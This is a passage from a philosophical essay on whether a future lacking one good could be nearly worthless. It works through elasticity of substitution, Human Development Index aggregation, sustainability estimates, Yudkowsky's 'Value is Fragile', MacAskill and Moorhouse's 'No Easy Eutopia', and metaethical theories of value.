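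Let x be the units of friendship and y the units of knowledge. Let m be the amount of knowledge needed to make up for each unit of friendship lost, when the loss is very small. The elasticity, σ, is the percentage change in y/x divided by the percentage change in m as we move between equally good worlds. If σ is 2, for example, m rises by about 1 percent when the ratio of knowledge to friendship rises by 2 percent.

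The usual formula assumes that σ is the same everywhere. If the two goods have equal weight, the value of a world is

V = (½xʳ + ½yʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

A small unit of friendship is then worth (y/x)^(1/σ) equally small units of knowledge. In a world with four times as much knowledge as friendship, that is one unit if σ is infinite, two if σ is 2, four if σ is 1, and sixteen if σ is ½. When σ is exactly 1, r is 0 and we can't use the formula for overall value directly, but it approaches √(xy) as σ approaches 1.

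Each of these four elasticities gives a rule for calculating the value of a world, and (10, 10) has a value of 10 under every rule. The table shows the total knowledge that keeps the value at 10 when friendship falls.

| Rule | σ | Friendship falls to 9 | to 5 | to 1 | to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, (x + y)/2 | infinite | 11 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| ((√x + √y)/2)² | 2 | 11.05 | 16.7 | 28.4 | 40 |
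| Geometric mean, √(xy) | 1 | 11.11 | 20 | 100 | no amount |
| Harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y) | ½ | 11.25 | no amount | no amount | no amount |

Under the arithmetic mean, a unit of knowledge adds the same value whether or not anyone has friends, so (0, 20) is as good as (10, 10). When σ is 2, knowledge loses some but not all of its worth without friendship, and it takes 40 units of knowledge to match (10, 10). The geometric mean multiplies the two goods. With one unit of friendship left, 100 units of knowledge keep the value at 10, but with none left the value is 0 however much knowledge there is. Under the harmonic mean, a world's value is always less than twice its amount of friendship, so no amount of knowledge can match (10, 10) once friendship has fallen to 5.

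Each good is essential when the elasticity (σ) is 1 or less. Above 1, some finite amount of knowledge always makes up for losing all friendship. The amount needed is 10 × 2^(σ/(σ − 1)), which is 40 when σ is 2 but 20,480 when σ is 1.1.

All four rules assign a number to every world, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. So every pair of worlds is comparable, even when no gain makes up for the loss. As with superior goods, line 3 of the original argument can be true although line 2 is false, but here friendship doesn't have to outrank knowledge, because all four rules treat the goods alike. Under the geometric mean, for example, (1,000, 0) and (0, 1,000) are both worth 0.

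Under the harmonic mean, no world with 5 units of friendship is as good as (10, 10), which has a value of 10, but (5, 95) comes close at 9.5. The value of the whole falls close to 0 only when friendship does.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines a country's life expectancy, education and income, each converted to a score between 0 and 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) proposed using the geometric mean instead, and the programme adopted it that year. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 from the arithmetic mean but only 0.62 from the geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores.

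Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country that has just suffered a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should surely put more effort into improving health than it would have without the crisis. But under the arithmetic mean, an improvement in health counts the same however bad health has become.

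Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the trade-offs that the new formula implies. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index the same if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. Under this formula, a policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised average annual income by 52 cents would have increased the country's index.

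This happens because the geometric mean responds to percentage changes in the scores. Zimbabwe's income per person was $176 a year, barely above the $163 at which the income score is 0, so its score was about 0.01. Another 52 cents hardly changed anyone's life, but it raised this score by several percent. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, reports another of Ravallion's calculations, that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next country in the ranking without raising its other scores.

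The programme had said of health, education and income that "we should not let changes in any of them go unnoticed". Anand replies with the example of a country that scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income. If its health score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. Anand thinks that an extra year of life should count equally everywhere, as it did in the old index, and recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

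Rodríguez answered that the HDI measures people's capabilities (their opportunities to pursue meaningful lives), not how much society values each component. On this view, the figure of 17,000 reflects how little extra income adds to capabilities in rich countries. But in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion pointed out that Rodríguez could not both dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant and criticise the old index for keeping them constant. That seems right, because an index that combines health and income has to imply some rate of exchange between them, whatever it is meant to measure.

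Rodríguez's example of the epidemic is a good argument against the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't support making every component essential. Health becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer under any finite elasticity, and at an elasticity of 2, enough of the other goods can still make up for its complete loss. The alternative index that Ravallion proposed in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) builds on work by the economist Satya Chakravarty, who gave each component diminishing returns and then added the results, so that a low score in one component doesn't reduce what the others contribute. However, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that although Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, they rank countries less sensibly.

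The dispute also shows that the results depend heavily on where a scale begins. An income score of 0 means $163 a year, which is desperate poverty but still some income. If the scale had started at a lower income, Zimbabwe's score would have been further from 0 and the formula would have given longer lives there more weight. The same problem would arise if someone measured friendship on a scale where a world full of friendly acquaintances scored 0. The geometric mean would then count everything else in that world as worthless, only because of where the scale started. Before we multiply goods together, we need to be sure that a score of 0 means the good is entirely absent.

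### Weak and strong sustainability

Environmental economists disagree about whether other wealth can make up for the loss of nature. Supporters of *weak sustainability* think machines, buildings and other human-made capital can largely replace natural capital such as forests and fisheries. On this view, a country may use up its forests if it invests enough of the proceeds. Supporters of *strong sustainability* think some natural capital has no adequate substitute, so each generation must preserve it whatever else it leaves behind.

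The world has been giving up some of one good while gaining more of the other. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* that between 1993 and 2016 the benefits people get from ecosystems declined by about 1 percent a year, while income per person grew by about 1.8 percent a year.

To find out how well income makes up for such losses, they collected 735 estimates from 396 studies in which people said what they would pay for benefits such as cleaner air or protected forests. Under the price formula given earlier, if people become richer while the amount of nature stays the same, y/x rises, and so should the price they will pay for a little more nature. The faster this price rises with income, the lower the elasticity of substitution. The researchers found that people with 10 percent more income would pay about 6 percent more,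 which implies an elasticity of 1.70 (95 percent confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). By this measure, market goods are substitutes for nature, but far from perfect ones.

If we apply these elasticities to the world with two goods, with nature in place of friendship and market goods in place of knowledge, modest changes in the estimate greatly change how much would compensate for a total loss of nature. At an elasticity of 1.70, a world that lost all its nature would need about 54 units of market goods to be as good as (10, 10). At 2.22 it would need about 35, and at 1.38 about 124. An earlier version of the analysis, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, used a somewhat different sample and found that the price rose by about 8 percent for every 10 percent rise in income. That implies an elasticity of 1.25, at which the world would need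 320 units.

A more direct method gives an elasticity on the other side of 1. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, asked more than 2,000 Germans to divide a budget between income and planting forest trees. Each participant made 30 choices, with the relative price of trees varying from 0.3 to 3. In some groups, the researchers carried out one randomly selected choice, so real money and trees were at stake. A participant who saw the two as perfect substitutes would always spend the whole budget on whichever was cheaper, and one participant did. Another took nearly equal amounts of both at every price, as if each were useless without the other.

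Among the 1,428 participants whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, the median elasticity was about 0.4. The newest version of the study, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (2026), by Drupp, Meya and colleagues, gives the same median. In the world with two goods, an elasticity of 0.4 would mean that no amount of market goods would make up for the loss once nature had fallen to about 6.3 units. But the estimates varied widely. The middle half ran from about 0.1 to 1, and some participants treated trees and income as near-perfect substitutes. If all these attitudes were permissible, a world without nature could be persistently incommensurable with (10, 10), since enough market goods would make it better on some rankings, but no amount would on others.

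This experiment is weak evidence that forests are essential. A participant who took only the income gave up a few new trees and still had the forests that Germany already has. Someone who split the budget evenly at every price may have been following a rule about fair giving, as people often do in the games the researchers adapted for their design. The experiment is better evidence that many people dislike lopsided choices than that they think income is worthless without trees.

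The Ocean Health Index is the arithmetic mean of a country's scores on ten goals, such as biodiversity, clean waters and tourism. In *Public Preferences for Index Aggregation Imply Lower Ocean Sustainability*, Disque, Bos and Drupp (2025) asked people to consider the overall state of the sea instead of small additions. They showed 6,611 people in 12 countries possible combinations of scores for two goals at a time and asked which combination best represented a healthy ocean. The median answer implied an elasticity of substitution of about 0.33, lower than that of the harmonic mean. Only about 1 percent of the estimates came close to perfect substitution, the assumption behind the official index.

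When Disque and colleagues recalculated the index to fit these answers, the average country's score fell from 72 to 57. It stayed well above 0, even though the rule makes every goal essential, because most countries had achieved every goal to some degree. The rule lowered their scores for being uneven rather than for lacking a goal altogether. The answers also reflect only what the public thinks a healthy ocean is, and biologists would have to determine whether fisheries would survive without clean water.

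### What could show that a good is essential

We can learn very little about total loss from small losses. When friendship falls from 10 to 9 in the table, the amount of knowledge needed to compensate ranges only from 11 to 11.25. A researcher who had observed only this small loss would have to tell 11.05 from 11.11 to know whether 40 units of knowledge could make up for losing all friendship or no amount could, and nobody can measure friendship or knowledge that precisely.

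Even a perfect measurement would establish the elasticity only for the amounts people had experienced. Suppose value follows the arithmetic mean in every world with at least 2 units of friendship, but is 0 in every world with less. A study of losses from 10 units down to 3 would correctly find that knowledge is a perfect substitute for friendship within that range. Similarly, a household with running water might give up a litre a day for a few pennies, but we cannot infer from this what would make up for having no water at all.

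The estimate of 1.70 comes mostly from small, local projects. When a study described several levels of improvement, Drupp and colleagues used the one closest to current conditions, because it was closest to what respondents had experienced. The researchers point out that if people need some minimum of nature, substitution becomes much harder as nature approaches that level. Even within their data, the elasticity does not seem to be constant. It was only about 0.5 for the quarter of the estimates with the highest incomes, although the margin of error was large.

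Sudden large losses are more informative. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reviews such evidence from industry, including a study by Carvalho and colleagues of how an earthquake affected Japanese firms and their suppliers. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 1.2 between inputs from different suppliers, but only 0.6 between these inputs as a whole and the firm's own labour and capital. So a firm could replace one supplier with another much more easily than it could do without supplies. Friendship may be similar. A person who loses touch with one friend can spend more time with others, but we can't infer from this that a person with no friends could make do with books.

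A low elasticity may also be temporary. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) estimates that eight American industries, including rail transport, paper products and oil extraction, have an elasticity of 0 between the materials and services they buy. At that elasticity, a firm short of one input gains nothing from having more of another. But a firm that can't replace an input this year may redesign its product in ten years, and people who lose a good may likewise find new ways to enjoy the rest.

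To test whether friendship is essential, we can leave it at 0 and change only the amount of knowledge, writing each life as (friendship, knowledge). If the geometric mean is correct, (0, 1,000) is no better than (0, 10), because both are worth nothing. If friendship merely outranks knowledge, (0, 1,000) can be much better than (0, 10) while still being worse than (10, 10). People who say that nothing could make up for the loss of their friends might mean either, so we can't tell from their refusal to trade which is true. We have to ask whether knowledge still improves a life without friendship.

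The lives of isolated people provide some evidence, but it needs careful interpretation. A prisoner in solitary confinement may get little from a shelf of books because loneliness has made it impossible to concentrate. Isolation has then reduced how much the prisoner learns, but not necessarily what learning is worth. Similarly, a government that abolishes free speech may bring research to a halt, so that a world with 10 units each of liberty and knowledge ends up at (0, 3) instead of (0, 10). These losses are serious and are a reason to protect goods on which others causally depend. But to show that liberty is essential in the relevant sense, someone would have to argue that the remaining 3 units of knowledge are worth little or nothing.

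An argument that one good loses its worth without another needs to explain why. This is easy for some missing goods, such as consciousness. If nobody is conscious, a library full of true books benefits no one. It is harder when the missing good is friendship. A hermit who spends years watching the night sky and finally understands why the planets move as they do seems to have gained something worth having, even with nobody to tell.

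## Whether a future missing one good is worth almost nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a future could lose nearly all its worth by lacking a single good. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he writes that human value has more than one dimension where "if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null". He adds that not every such loss would be ruinous, so it is a thesis about only certain goods. His thesis differs from the claim that a small error in specifying an AI's goals would be disastrous, which depends on how AI systems acquire goals and how much power they gain.

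To illustrate the thesis, Yudkowsky imagines minds that control the whole future and share almost all human values:

- One mind never gets bored. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another cares about pleasant feelings but not about whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, and has done none of these things.
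- Another doesn't care about conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that if we lost just one, the future would lose most of its expected value. This is a weaker claim than saying the future would be worth almost nothing, since a future that loses 60 percent of its value has lost most of it but is still worth a good deal. He also says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had only these few qualities. So he doesn't require the future to resemble the present, and would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine.

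Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The background he mentions mostly concerns whether other minds would share our values. For example, he argues that an intelligent being need not get bored, even though it has to explore to find better ways of doing things. An efficient machine would explore only for as long as exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best method it had found. This explains how a future without boredom could come about, but not why it would be worth so little.

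### What is wrong with the three futures

The mind that replays one experience never gets bored, so it enjoys the thousandth replay as much as the first. If its future is nearly worthless, repetition must reduce the value of an experience without reducing the enjoyment. MacAskill develops such a theory in *The Saturation View* (2026), based on work with Christian Tarsney. On this theory, each near-duplicate of an experience adds less value to the world than the one before, and their total value approaches a limit.

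How much a repetitive future loses depends on how quickly replays lose value. Suppose the first replay is worth 1 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. A million replays are worth less than 2, while a million equally good but different experiences are worth a million. But if each replay is worth only a millionth less than the one before, a million replays are worth about 632,000, or 63 percent as much as the varied experiences. So someone can agree that repetition reduces value and still deny that it makes the future worth almost nothing.

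Others deny that repetition matters. *The Saturation View* itself notes that on many theories of population ethics, the best possible future consists almost entirely of near-identical lives. *The Reified Referent*, a reply to MacAskill, objects that a change can't make a world better if no individual gains from it. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* pointed out that many people happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times.

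The example also removes more than one good. Yudkowsky thinks an activity becomes boring once it has no new insights to offer, so a mind that replays one moment forever also loses discovery. It loses any friendship that could develop, too. We may be reacting to the loss of all these goods together.

The future of the mind with illusory feelings also lacks most of the goods on any pluralist's list, since it contains no real love, knowledge, achievement or help. Yudkowsky grants that the future would be good if the mind pursued both the feelings and the things they are about. Perhaps the feelings depend on those things for their worth, as comfortable seats depend on an engine. But if we leave those things out and vary only the feelings, a future of blissful illusions seems better than one of mildly pleasant illusions, so the feelings keep at least some of their worth. Even if one real friendship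 were superior to any number of illusory ones, the illusory ones could still be worth having.

Consciousness is the best case for dependence. If nobody experiences anything, a million discoveries seem no better than a thousand. Yudkowsky isn't sure such a future is possible, but says a universe without witnesses might as well not exist. Most philosophers would agree that consciousness contributes a great deal to moral importance, though not all think it is necessary. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues that we should take seriously the view that a being matters because of how its mind functions, and that consciousness may contribute relatively little. If he is right, a society of unconscious discoverers might have considerable value.

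Yudkowsky thinks the futures in all three examples are obviously and enormously worse than a good one, so none of the examples relies on incommensurability.

### How much value a friendless world keeps

In the earlier example, each ranking gives friendship a weight of w and knowledge a weight of 1 − w, so (10, 10) is always worth 10. If the world loses all its friendship and its knowledge doubles, the resulting world, (0, 20), is worth 20(1 − w), which is 2(1 − w) times its original value. If the world instead loses all its knowledge and its friendship doubles, it is worth 2w times its original value.

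| Weight on friendship (w) | Share kept at (0, 20) | Share kept at (20, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 133% | 67% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2/3 | 67% | 133% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 198% |

If the permissible weights on friendship run from 1/3 to 2/3, (0, 20) and (10, 10) are incommensurable. But the friendless world, (0, 20), keeps at least two-thirds of the original value on every permissible ranking, so value is not fragile in this case. If the weights run from 1/3 to 0.99, the friendless world is nearly worthless on some permissible rankings and better than the original on others, so neither calling it a disaster nor calling it an improvement is a mistake.

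Fragility is simply true only if the friendless world is nearly worthless on every permissible ranking. If "nearly worthless" means keeping no more than 10 percent of the value of (10, 10), every permissible weight on friendship must be at least 0.95. But then every ranking puts (0, 20) below (10, 10). The two worlds are therefore no longer incommensurable, since that would require the rankings to differ on which is better.

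Giving friendship a high weight is not enough to support line 4 either, because line 4 is the claim that a world without friendship is worth almost nothing, however much of the other goods it has. Even if friendship has a weight of 0.99, enough knowledge makes up for its loss. Every friendless world is worthless only if friendship has a weight of 1, and then knowledge adds no value even to a world with friendship.

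In each row of the table, the two shares add up to 200 percent, so at least one of the two losses leaves the world no worse than before. If the remaining good doesn't increase, (0, 10) keeps a share of 1 − w and (10, 0) keeps a share of w, so at most one of the losses can remove more than half the value. The same limit applies to any number of goods whose contributions we add. If friendship accounts for 60 percent of the world's value, the other goods together account for only 40 percent. Yudkowsky believes that *more than one* single loss would be ruinous, which is possible only if the goods depend on one another.

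### Value as a product

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest one way that goods could depend on one another in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. They use "eutopia" for a future nearly as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. They argue that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of that value.

One way to value a future is to compare it with a gamble between extinction, which counts as 0, and the best feasible future, which counts as 1. A future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least 0.5.

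MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They then look for serious flaws that its inhabitants could fail to notice. People might own conscious digital beings and treat them much worse than they should, or fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. If autonomy and growth are part of a good life, a universe full of these machines could lack almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a future full of friendship and achievement could waste resources that would have produced far more bliss.

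This last example doesn't depend on pluralism. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good, could find the world of friendship and achievement almost worthless compared with a universe of happiness machines. So a person can be very demanding about the future and still reject line 1 of the original argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to explain how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose that six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would make the product about 0.64.

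In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so every added factor halves the average value of the future. With five factors, the average is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile then has a value of only 0.034, about 7 percent of the 0.48 reached at the 99.9th percentile.

The product, like the geometric mean, is 0 whenever any factor is 0, so if friendship is a factor, a future without friendship is worth 0. This model therefore supports line 4 directly, but it doesn't rely on incommensurability, because it assigns every future a number.

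### Doubts about the product

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the model with a comparison to individual lives. Someone may have good relationships, money and physical health but suffer from severe depression. They suggest that this person's well-being might be much closer to the median than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, and it shows that a single problem can make a life much worse. But a median life is far from worthless, so the comparison supports a weaker claim than line 4.

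The numbers are also low partly because they come from a product instead of a geometric mean. With five factors, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, so both rules rank futures in the same order, but they differ in how much better they make one future than another. By the geometric mean, the future at the 75th percentile scores 0.51 and the future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.86. The first is 59 percent as good as the second instead of 7 percent, which is enough to make it mostly great by comparison.

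The essay defines value by gambles, so these rules differ in which risks they imply are worth taking. If all five factors are at 0.5, the product implies that this future is only as good as a gamble with a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect future and extinction otherwise. The geometric mean implies that it is as good as an even chance of each. Someone who agrees that all five factors are essential can still find the product's implication hard to believe.

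The results also depend on how we count the factors. If we divide happiness into joy, contentment and relief, and treat each as an independent factor, the average value of the future falls to a quarter of what it was, although the future hasn't changed. The results depend on the assumption of independence as well. If one cause, such as good government, raised or lowered all five factors together so that they always had the same score, the average value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03.

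A reader raised a related problem in the discussion of the summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* If value is the product of very many factors, correcting one mistake will still leave the future close to worthless because of the others. MacAskill replied that this may be true with 100 factors but not with five. With 100 factors, the average value would be less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. On such a model, a future would usually be almost worthless even before it lost friendship, so the loss would hardly explain its low value.

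Finally, a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative, so it cannot represent a future that is worse than an empty one, such as a future full of torture. Allowing negative factors would not solve this, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a future with both terrible suffering and terrible injustice could be rated as good.

### Falling short of the best

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue, without relying on the product model, that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best by their standards. On some of these views, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy might fall far short, since the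 best uses of resources are probably much better than most others.

Other views set an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can make only a small difference to the total. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, a good civilisation could get close to it fairly easily. But suppose we count good and bad things separately, with the same kind of limit for each, and one happy solar system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars that used one part in 10²² of its resources badly would then contain a solar system's worth of bad things, which would cancel half the achievable value.

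If we subtracted the bad things from the good before applying the limit, the view would be "easygoing". MacAskill and Moorhouse find this view implausible because a tiny change in a vast future could move it from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. They conclude that only a narrow range of moral views is easygoing.

These arguments are about how far a future falls short of the best, not whether it has little worth. On the view that value grows with resources, the common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing *compared with* billions of flourishing galaxies, even if it lacks no kind of good. But MacAskill and Moorhouse say that many of the futures they rank so low would be wonderful in absolute terms. Similarly, (10, 10) is negligible next to a world with a trillion units of each good, but nobody would call it ruined. Line 4 is alarming only if "next to nothing" means hardly better than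 no future at all.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only moral views on which, for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. In a note, they call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave the consequences of dropping it to further work. Their case for demanding standards therefore sets incommensurability aside.

Allowing incommensurability could make the standards easier to meet. Suppose people can divide 20 units between friendship and knowledge however they like, and the permissible weights on each good run from 1/3 to 2/3. The permissible rankings disagree about which good matters more, so no division is better than any other on all of them. Every division also achieves at least half of the best possible value on every permissible ranking, so all of these worlds are mostly great by that standard. With weights from 0.01 to 0.99, however, a world with 20 units of knowledge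 and no friendship would achieve only about 1 percent of the best value on the ranking most favourable to friendship. The result therefore depends on how widely reasonable people can differ about the weights.

### Having less of a good and having none

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that Yudkowsky's examples show value to be fragile in any ordinary sense, because each one reduces some component of value to zero. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But a program that has learned from many photographs rarely produces a face without a nose. Grace suggests that leaving out boredom is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory. She can't think of a slight difference in values, such as caring a little more about satisfaction than about joy,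 that would be catastrophic.

Her comparison is mainly about what AI systems will learn, but her distinction also matters for line 4. Under the geometric mean, a world that loses nine-tenths of its friendship, going from (10, 10) to (1, 10), keeps about 32 percent of its value. If we multiply the two goods instead, it keeps 10 percent. These are terrible losses, but a good can be essential without every shortage of it being ruinous. Applying line 4 to a real future requires showing that the good would disappear completely or almost completely.

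Joe Carlsmith raises a different doubt in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in an experience machine that supplies perfect illusions. Yudkowsky's view implies that a future shaped by their values would be almost worthless, hardly better than his standard example of an empty future, one shaped by a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. These friends might change their minds if they thought about it more, but Carlsmith says nobody has yet given good grounds for expecting people to converge in this way.

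Carlsmith then asks where this kind of suspicion would stop. Two hedonists might have slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, and each might find the other's ideal universe worthless. A person might even distrust her own future self, whose values could change after she read a book or fell in love. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this extreme view to Yudkowsky, and he leaves open whether value is fragile. But he believes many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

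Carlsmith's friends could be wrong, so their opinions don't refute Yudkowsky. But their opinions make line 4 harder to reconcile with a generous view of which preferences are permissible. If it is permissible to think that a universe of endless bliss is splendid, that universe is not almost worthless on every permissible ranking. A defender of fragility has to explain why Carlsmith's friends are mistaken about value. Pointing out that bliss and variety have no common measure would not help, because that is a reason to tolerate different ways of weighing them.

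### The variety of good lives

Isaiah Berlin and Joseph Raz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the conflict of values. Berlin thought people could pursue many different ends and still be fully rational. Raz thought people who neglect their musical abilities need not have worse lives than musicians. A nun in a silent order and a mother of six can both live well, though neither can have everything that is good in the other's life. If missing one important good made a life nearly worthless, hardly anyone's life would be worth much. On this view, incommensurability helps explain why there are so many good ways to live.

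One can reply that a good missing from one life is very different from a good missing everywhere. The nun has no children, but other people do, and she can be glad that they do. A world in which nobody had children, or nobody had friends, might be much worse than we would expect from looking at a single life without them.

To see what this reply requires, suppose there are ten people, and that friendship and knowledge are both essential, so we combine them by the geometric mean. We could calculate the value of each life and add the results, or we could total each good across all ten people and then combine the two totals.

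| Ten people | Value of each life, added up | Value of the world's totals |
|---|---|---|
| All have (10, 10) | 100 | 100 |
| Five have (20, 0) and five have (0, 20) | 0 | 100 |
| All have (0, 20) | 0 | 0 |

If both goods are essential to each life, the five scholars and the five companions all have worthless lives, which Berlin and Raz would reject. If both goods are essential only to the world as a whole, a world containing both groups is as good as one where everybody has both goods, while a world of scholars alone is worth nothing. Only the view in the last column is consistent with both line 4 and the variety of good lives.

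But using the geometric mean has a strange consequence. Suppose a world has a billion units of knowledge and one unit of friendship, shared by the only two friends left. The geometric mean of these totals is about 31,600. If the two friends drift apart, the value of the whole world drops to 0, even though no knowledge has been lost. It is hard to believe that the end of one friendship could make a billion units of knowledge worthless. A less extreme rule could treat the last friendship as very valuable without making the value of everything else depend on it, but that rule would not support line 4.

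A better reason to worry about a good missing everywhere is that its absence may affect everyone. Raz held that people need an adequate range of worthwhile options to live autonomously. A hermit can normally choose solitude over friendship, but not in a world without friendship. Yudkowsky adds that the loss may be permanent, because once nobody cares about a good, nobody will want to bring it back. These are strong reasons to prevent such a loss, especially if it lasts for millions of years. But people with many other options can still live autonomously, and permanently losing friendship doesn't make what remains less valuable.

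Some goods were also once missing everywhere. For most of human existence, nobody could read a novel or hear a symphony, and people still had friendships and discoveries worth having. Yudkowsky could accept this, because he doesn't claim that every loss is ruinous. The question is which goods, like consciousness, a future must have to be worth much. Some hermits seem to live well, so a world of contented hermits would contain many good lives and could hardly be worth almost nothing. We can't make the same argument about consciousness, because no good lives lack it, unless Levy's suspicion is right.

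## Whether the answer depends on what value is

A contented hermit values a solitary life, and such a life seems good. It may be good because the hermit values it, or the hermit may value it because it is good. Line 5 of the original argument implies that we needn't decide which, because lines 1 to 4 hold whatever value is.

### Theories of what value is

*Realists* think that things can be valuable whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond worth $1,000. The diamond would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was. Realists think the value of friendship is like the diamond's composition in that it doesn't depend on what people think.

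Philosophers who reject realism disagree about what to put in its place:

- *Subjectivists* think that things are good because of someone's attitudes. In the narrowest version, "friendship is good" means "I approve of friendship". In others, a thing is good if people want it, or would want it if they knew more.
- *Constructivists* think that a judgement about value is true if it withstands a certain kind of scrutiny.
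- *Expressivists* think that someone who calls friendship good is expressing an attitude, not reporting one. A. J. Ayer thought that saying "stealing money is wrong" was like saying "stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone, which is neither true nor false.
- *Error theorists* think that people who call things good are trying to say something true but never succeed, because nothing has value. Atheists think the same about people who say that God loves us.

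Sharon Street, the best-known recent constructivist, holds that a judgement about a person's reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements (Greif 2025, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*). She imagines one creature that values only its own survival and another that values only its own death. Neither is mistaken, since neither has any other value to judge by. But if they come across a poisonous plant, the creature that values survival has a reason not to eat it, even if it doesn't know about the poison, and the creature that values death has a reason to eat it.

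Kantian constructivists want reasons that don't vary like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they base moral obligations on our nature as rational agents, so that the obligations bind every rational being.

### Counting values without saying what they are

Value pluralism is compatible with any theory of what value is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006). Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* suggests a way of counting values that helps to show why. A hedonist who listed everything good would say that each item is good because it is an episode of pleasure or, like a life or a world, contains some. The hedonist is a monist, because a single property explains what makes things good. Someone whose explanations also had to mention beauty or knowledge would be a pluralist. We can classify both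 people without asking whether pleasure would be good if nobody wanted it.

Tucker objects to a definition on which a kind of value counts as basic only if we can't analyse it. Franz Brentano believed in just one kind of goodness but analysed it in terms of what it is fitting to love. The definition would make him neither a monist nor a pluralist, which seems absurd. Tucker says such definitions "confuse meta-ethics with axiology", the theory of what is good.

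We can therefore combine either answer about the number of values with either answer about their source:

| | One basic value | Several basic values |
|---|---|---|
| Value does not depend on attitudes | Pleasure alone is good, whatever anyone wants | Pleasure, knowledge and friendship are each good, whatever anyone wants |
| Value depends on attitudes | Pleasure alone is good, because it is all that people want for its own sake | Pleasure, knowledge and friendship are each good, because people want each for its own sake |

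W. D. Ross was a realist and a pluralist. G. E. Moore was also a realist. He was a monist in the sense that he believed in a single property of goodness, but he was a pluralist by Tucker's test because he thought that pleasure, beauty and some relationships all had that property for different reasons.

Views on which value depends on desire can also be hard to classify as monist or pluralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which whatever a certain person wants is good, and she wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge. These are good only because she wants them, but she wants each for its own sake. James Griffin, who explained well-being by informed desires, thought his account was compatible with a strong form of pluralism.

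How goods combine is also a separate question from what value is. Friendship and knowledge are both essential if the geometric mean is the right rule for combining them, but neither is essential if the arithmetic mean is right. A realist could believe that either rule is objectively correct, a subjectivist could believe that people's preferences follow either rule, and an expressivist could prefer worlds that score well by either rule.

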